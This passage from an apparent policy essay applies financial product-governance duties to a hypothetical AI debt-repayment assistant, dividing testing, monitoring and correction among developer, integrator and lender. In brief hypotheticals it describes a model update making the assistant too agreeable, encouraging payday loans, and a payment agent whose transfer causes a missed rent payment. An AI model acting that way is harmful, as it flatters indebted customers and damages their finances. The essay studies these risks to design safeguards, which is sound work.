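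Workday most resembles an integrator, so the case offers little guidance on the developer of a general-purpose model. Chang thinks a developer that merely publishes a model's weights would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a different kind of case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over a false statement by ChatGPT. The journalist who received the statement recognised it as false within about 90 minutes, whereas a job applicant never sees the hiring tool's output and so has no chance to correct it.

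### Two people seeking compensation

The table compares a British customer who bought an unsuitable investment with a person in the EU who was harmed by an AI application.

| Route | Financial customer | Person harmed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the firm | The firm must investigate and reply | The deployer may reply, but the AI Act sets no procedure for compensation |
| Free independent decision | The Financial Ombudsman Service can make a decision that binds the firm if the customer accepts it | No general AI ombudsman exists |
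| Action by a regulator | The FCA can make firms compensate whole groups of customers | Authorities can order corrections and impose fines, which do not go to the victim |
| The firm has failed | A compensation scheme pays eligible claims up to a limit | Member states may set up a scheme for injuries from defective products, but do not have to |
| Court | Possible for some breaches | Product liability for injuries; discrimination or negligence law for other harm |

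Financial customers usually know which firm to complain to, though the Financial Services Consumer Panel fears that the firms will then disagree about who was at fault. But a rejected job applicant may not know that the retailer used AI, let alone who made the tool.

The options for someone harmed by an AI decision also depend on the deployer's industry. If a British bank uses a faulty model to refuse a loan, the customer may be able to complain to the financial ombudsman, because the bank is a regulated firm. If a retailer uses the same model to reject a job application, the applicant will probably have to go to an employment tribunal. Lawmakers could extend existing complaints bodies to cover more AI decisions without creating a new one for all of AI.

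### Is liability enough by itself?

Some people would rely on liability instead of detailed duties. If firms have to pay for the harm they cause, each has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Firms can also use contracts to assign a task to whichever of them can do it most cheaply. Regulators then don't need detailed technical knowledge, such as how to test a robot.

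Liability encourages firms to prevent harm only if they expect to pay for it. Suppose a model's fault will harm 100 people a year, causing each €30,000 in damage, and better testing would prevent this for €1 million. A developer that had to compensate everyone would owe €3 million, so it would do the testing. If only 20 victims could prove their claims, it would owe €600,000 and would save money by leaving the fault in place. Testing would be cheaper only if at least 34 claims succeeded. The Directive's presumptions should increase the number of successful claims, but nobody yet knows by how much.

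A small firm may also be unable to pay damages. An integrator with €400,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the prospect of a €3 million bill gives it little reason to spend €1 million on safety. Joint liability helps the victims if the model was defective, because they can claim from the developer. If the fault was entirely in the robot's design, the developer has a defence and the victims may recover very little. The Directive does not require the integrator to have insurance.

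Liability works worst when many people each suffer a small or invisible loss. In the earlier example of a recruitment tool that favoured younger applicants, about 100 older applicants lost a place, and none of them can tell that they did. If each place was worth €500, the total loss was €50,000, but no one would sue alone for €500. A collective case like Mobley's spreads the legal costs, but it is slow. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the court has not ruled on whether the software discriminated.

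Britain's experience with payment protection insurance is also discouraging. The prospect of paying compensation did not stop firms from selling the policies, perhaps because they thought few customers would complain.

Liability still has an advantage over detailed rules because it can apply to a danger that no regulator foresaw. The Directive also lets rules support liability claims. If the robot's maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent burns, the visitor does not have to prove separately that the robot was defective. This makes her claim easier to win, and the threat of such claims gives firms a reason to follow clear rules even where the authorities have too few staff to check.

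## The financial model applied to one AI product

Suppose a British lender offers customers who are behind on their loans an AI assistant for planning repayments. The lender bought it from a software company, the integrator, which built it on a general-purpose model. The integrator pays the model's developer for API access on the same standard terms as thousands of other customers. The division of duties in this example is an analogy with financial regulation. It is not existing law, and no regulator has proposed it.

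The nearest published suggestion seems to be in *Aligning Product Regulation and Corporate Governance* (Armour, 2021), a set of lecture slides. Armour, an Oxford professor of law and finance, advised financial firms to connect AI compliance with product governance, so that staff would ask whether a system clearly benefits customers instead of working through a generic checklist. The advice concerned processes inside a single firm and did not divide duties between a bank and the company that made its model.

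Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) consider the whole supply chain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, research that Microsoft supported financially. They argue that a regulated firm should keep primary responsibility for the AI it uses, but that regulation should also cover the suppliers that shape the risk. Otherwise the firm may be liable for dangers it can't understand or control. They do not propose target markets for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules* (2024) looks to other regulated sectors for lessons but warns that they "do not map neatly" onto AI.

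### Who would do what

The lender has 20,000 customers in financial difficulty. A customer types in their income, bills and debts, and the assistant suggests a budget and an order in which to pay. The order matters because someone who pays a credit card bill before the rent could lose their home. In this example, the FCA regulates the lender but not the other two firms.

The table gives each duty to the firm with the best combination of knowledge and control. Teichmann (2026) uses similar principles to divide duties under the AI Act, but also considers who benefits from the system.

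| Duty | Who has it | What the firm does | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define limits | Integrator, within the developer's usage policy | Describes whom the assistant suits and which questions it must pass to a person | It designed the assistant for this purpose |
| Refine the user group | Lender | Chooses which of its customers to offer it to | Only the lender has their records |
| Test | Developer for the model, integrator for the assistant | Looks for general faults in the model, or for bad debt guidance | Each can change the part it tests |
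| Inform | Each firm, to the next in the chain | Passes on known faults, limits and planned updates; the lender tells customers | Each deals directly with the next |
| Monitor | Integrator for conversations, lender for results | Looks for bad answers, or for missed payments afterwards | Neither can see both |
| Report | Whichever firm finds a fault | Tells its partners, and the developer if the model may be the cause | The firm that finds a fault often can't fix it |
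| Correct | Whichever firm controls the faulty part | Fixes it, while the lender suspends the assistant if necessary | Nobody else can change that part |

The integrator might define the assistant's users as adults in Britain with ordinary loan and card debts, and exclude anyone facing eviction, court action or bankruptcy. The lender applies this definition to its own customers. It finds 1,500 facing court action and another 2,500 whose records show that they need extra help, and sends all 4,000 to a trained adviser. It offers the assistant to the other 16,000.

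The lender's records won't identify everyone who needs help. Under its June 2026 proposals, the FCA would generally let a manufacturer rely on distributors to identify and support vulnerable people. But it expects more from the manufacturer if a product's features could harm vulnerable people or if many people in the target market are likely to be vulnerable. Almost everyone who uses a debt assistant is under strain, so the integrator would have to design the assistant for vulnerable users from the start. It could, for instance, pass the conversation to a person when someone says they can't afford food.

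The lender also has a conflict of interest, because it gains if customers pay its own loan first. EU manufacturers must check for such conflicts when they design an investment. Here, the integrator should fix the order of payments and stop the lender from changing it. The lender could still press for a more favourable order, since it pays for the assistant. If the integrator published the order, debt charities could object to it.

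Reed and colleagues suggest a workable standard for testing: an AI system should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The integrator could describe 500 invented households to the assistant and to qualified debt advisers. If the advisers recommended a harmful order of payments for 10 households and the assistant did so for 25, the assistant would fail, even though it avoided this mistake 95% of the time.

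To monitor the assistant properly, the integrator and the lender have to combine what they know. Each month, the lender could report what percentage of the assistant's users missed their next loan payment, compared with similar customers who spoke to its staff. If 12% of the assistant's users missed a payment and only 9% of the other customers did, the integrator would know to examine the conversations.

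Reed and colleagues warn that a firm may prefer to monitor as little as possible, because careful monitoring can produce evidence against it. Australia penalises financial firms that miss warning signs they should reasonably have noticed, and similar penalties would be appropriate for all three firms here.

A fault in the model is the hardest to correct. Suppose an update makes the model too agreeable, and the assistant encourages customers who propose taking out a payday loan to cover their arrears. The lender can suspend the assistant within minutes, and the integrator can return to an older version if the developer still offers one. But only the developer can fix the model it hosts, and only the lender can contact the customers who have already followed the advice.

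### Is the developer a manufacturer?

The table applies the FCA's five proposed signs of substantive control as if they covered software companies.

| Sign of control | Developer | Integrator | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on core design or operation | Yes, since its model writes the answers | Yes | Very little |
| Began bringing the parts together | No | Yes | Only if it commissioned the assistant |
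| Coordinates the other firms | No | Yes | No |
| Can decide core features and has the expertise | For the model only | Yes | Can refuse the assistant, but may be unable to redesign it |
| Presents itself as a main provider | No | Sometimes | Yes, if it uses its own brand |

The integrator is clearly a principal manufacturer. The lender is probably a distributor if it only puts its name on a finished product, but it could be a principal manufacturer if it commissioned the assistant and chose its main features. The developer shows one strong sign of control, but it did not decide to make a debt assistant and may not know this one exists, so treating the developer as a principal manufacturer would be odd.

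The developer could still be a secondary manufacturer. The FCA's draft definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that contributes to a product's design or operation, and the draft guidance mentions firms that make a component. It would fit this description unless one of the exclusions applied.

Two exclusions come close to covering the developer, although the FCA wrote both for investments. The exclusion for components supplied without any arrangement does not fit, because the developer has a contract with the integrator. The exclusion for standard derivatives fits better, because the developer sells everyone the same model on the same terms. By analogy, the developer would have no duties for the assistant.

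The contract for a standard derivative specifies the derivative's payoff, so the manufacturer can calculate how the product will perform if share prices halve. An integrator has no equivalent specification of how a model will answer someone who asks whether to pay the rent or the credit card bill, so it can only test many examples and hope they are representative.

A derivative's terms also normally stay the same after the sale, whereas the developer may update the model every few months. A lack of tailoring is a reasonable sign that a derivative's supplier has little influence on the retail product, but with a model it means only that the developer influences many products in the same way.

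The FCA considers the role of IT system suppliers too remote for the Consumer Duty. A developer might instead compare itself to one of these suppliers, but its model composes the guidance that the customer reads, whereas a database returns records that a company has stored in it.

An exclusion for software could depend on the developer's influence on the guidance instead of on tailoring. To measure that influence, the integrator could run its 500 households through the assistant, then run them again with a competitor's model. It could then restore the original model, rewrite its own instructions and run the households a third time. If the new model changed 90 payment plans and the new instructions changed 30, this would be evidence that the developer's influence is large. The results would depend on how different the two models were and how much the integrator rewrote. The integrator would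 also have to repeat each test, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Schnurr makes a related suggestion about the AI Act, that a system's provider should be able to ask for more information about components with a greater effect on the system's risks. The FCA proposes the same principle for the Consumer Duty, and on that principle the developer should be a secondary manufacturer with limited duties.

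Even the secondary duties would need adjusting. A developer can't consider how its model affects each of thousands of applications, but it could consider the effect on a class of uses, such as guidance for people in financial difficulty. It would test the model for faults likely to matter in that class, answer integrators' reasonable questions and warn them before updating it.

### If the model is tuned, downloaded or allowed to act

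If the developer tunes the model for the integrator, using 20,000 past conversations between debt advisers and their clients, its position is much like that of a bank that designs a custom option for a structured product. It is therefore a secondary manufacturer and can't use the exclusion for standard components. It has to test the tuned version, check whether the tuning weakened any safeguards, and explain the results. If it also decides which debts the assistant tells people to pay first, it may share control of the product and become a second principal manufacturer.

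If the integrator does the tuning, the duty to test the tuned version moves to the integrator, while the developer explains the original. Schnurr points out that an integrator that works through a cloud company may have a contract with that company but none with the developer or the supplier of its training data. The integrator may also tune the model once but connect it to information that changes constantly. For a debt assistant, this could include benefit rates, which the integrator would have to keep checking.

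If the integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it becomes responsible for monitoring and correcting the model, because nobody else can see or change that copy. The developer keeps the duties it can carry out before release and can publish warnings afterwards. The FCA's exclusion for components supplied without any arrangement would fit the developer better in this case, though the model still writes the answers.

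An integrator without the staff to maintain a model should not use one for debt guidance, just as a European distributor must not sell an investment that it can't get enough information about. Williams and colleagues point out that later modifications may carry greater risks once the weights are public, so the developer's tests before release also matter more.

An agent that can make payments would change the duties most. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA, reports that one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them, with strong demand in debt advice. Suppose a customer tells the assistant to clear her arrears and gives it access to her bank account. It pays the lender £300 on the first of the month, and her rent payment fails on the third. If the assistant had only suggested the payment, she might have noticed the problem and refused.

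Mills warns that a single consent may not be enough for a system that acts continuously, and that customers may suffer harm before they notice it. The integrator should therefore set limits that the model can't override. For example, ordinary software could block any payment that would leave the customer too little for rent, and ask the customer to approve any payment over £100. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that a firm must restrict what an agent is technically able to do, as well as review its decisions.

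The integrator also has to monitor payments as they happen. If 5,000 customers each let the assistant make four payments a month, spending two minutes on each payment would take about 667 hours a month, the work of four or five full-time employees. With automatic limits, staff could concentrate on unusual payments.

Correcting a mistake now includes returning money. The lender can refund a payment it received, but it can't take money back from another creditor. The lender also can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority's automated system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no official had personally decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected the argument.

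The developer would have to test how the model behaves over a long series of actions. If it also supplied the software that plans and carries out the payments, it would have much more control over how the assistant operates and might become a principal manufacturer. If the integrator combined several agents, it would have to test them together because, as Schnurr notes, agents can jointly produce behaviour that none would produce alone.

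### Objections to the comparison

In finance, two firms can rely on each other partly because a regulator can inspect and punish both. Technology suppliers have usually been outside financial regulators' direct supervision, though *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) predicts that this will change. The lender's partners are unregulated, so the lender would answer to the FCA for the whole assistant, including a model it did not choose.

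The lender can replace some of the missing supervision with a contract. Reed and colleagues explain that the FCA requires regulated firms to ensure that their IT contractors disclose important problems, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. As a result, many suppliers now offer special terms for financial firms. The lender could demand the same terms from the integrator, but it has no contract with the developer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) relays a term for this problem, the "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can't see its suppliers' suppliers.

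Independent testing would help with this. If 40 lenders used the assistant and each paid £80,000 to test it, they would spend £3.2 million in total. Sharing one test would cost each lender £2,000. They would need a tester that the integrator did not choose or pay, and each lender would still have to check that the test cases resembled its own customers.

Regulation may eventually reach some of these suppliers. The FCA will review the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months of the Mills Review, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. However, the Treasury sets that boundary. The Treasury can also put critical suppliers under financial regulators' supervision, but only if their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Poor guidance on debt for a few thousand people would not meet that test.

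The assistant may also harm people who are not customers. The FCA's draft duties for secondary manufacturers protect retail customers in the target market, but a bad payment plan can also cause a customer's partner and children to lose their home. The integrator could list such people among those the assistant affects and include households with joint tenants in its tests. Monitoring is harder, because the partner may have no account with the lender and may not know that the assistant exists. The lender could accept complaints from anyone affected, but it would probably receive few. The financial model gives these people only weak protection, so they would still depend mainly on other laws.

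Defining a target market also doesn't protect anyone from severe misuse. A fraudster could use the same model to write messages that impersonate a debt charity, and Williams and colleagues discuss worse dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The integrator can limit its assistant to questions about debt, but a criminal can use another product. The developer therefore has to test for these dangers and guard against them whoever its customers are, and product governance could only supplement that work. The AI Act already requires such testing and safeguards for models with systemic risk.

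Developers could also object that they have too many customers to vet. If a developer had 50,000 integrators and spent four hours on each, vetting them would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 full-time reviewers. But if only 1,000 integrators worked in high-risk fields such as debt guidance, two or three reviewers could check all of those in a year. The developer could identify them by asking integrators to declare their field and spot-checking the answers.

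Requests for information create a similar burden. Schnurr warns that a supplier with many customers could receive so many broad requests that it would be slow to answer the important ones. The paper recommends that suppliers publish general information once and share more sensitive details with individual customers in confidence. A trusted third party could verify the most sensitive material. In this case, the developer could publish its general tests on financial guidance and give the integrator detailed results on request.

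Finally, heavy duties on developers could entrench the largest ones. The law firm Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that respondents to the review already saw few model providers, cloud companies and chip makers in the AI supply chain. If testing a model for debt guidance cost £2 million, a developer with annual revenue of £1 billion would spend 0.2% of it on testing, while one with £10 million would spend 20%.

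Moving the duty to integrators would not necessarily help small firms. If 500 integrators each spent £20,000 looking for the same faults in one model, they would spend £10 million in total, and many of them would be smaller than the developer. Regulators or debt charities could better reduce the cost by publishing a common set of test cases for any developer to use. A developer could also skip the tests if it prohibited the use of its model for debt guidance and enforced the ban. Small developers would still find it harder than large ones to sell to lenders, but exempting them would expose customers to the same faults with less testing.
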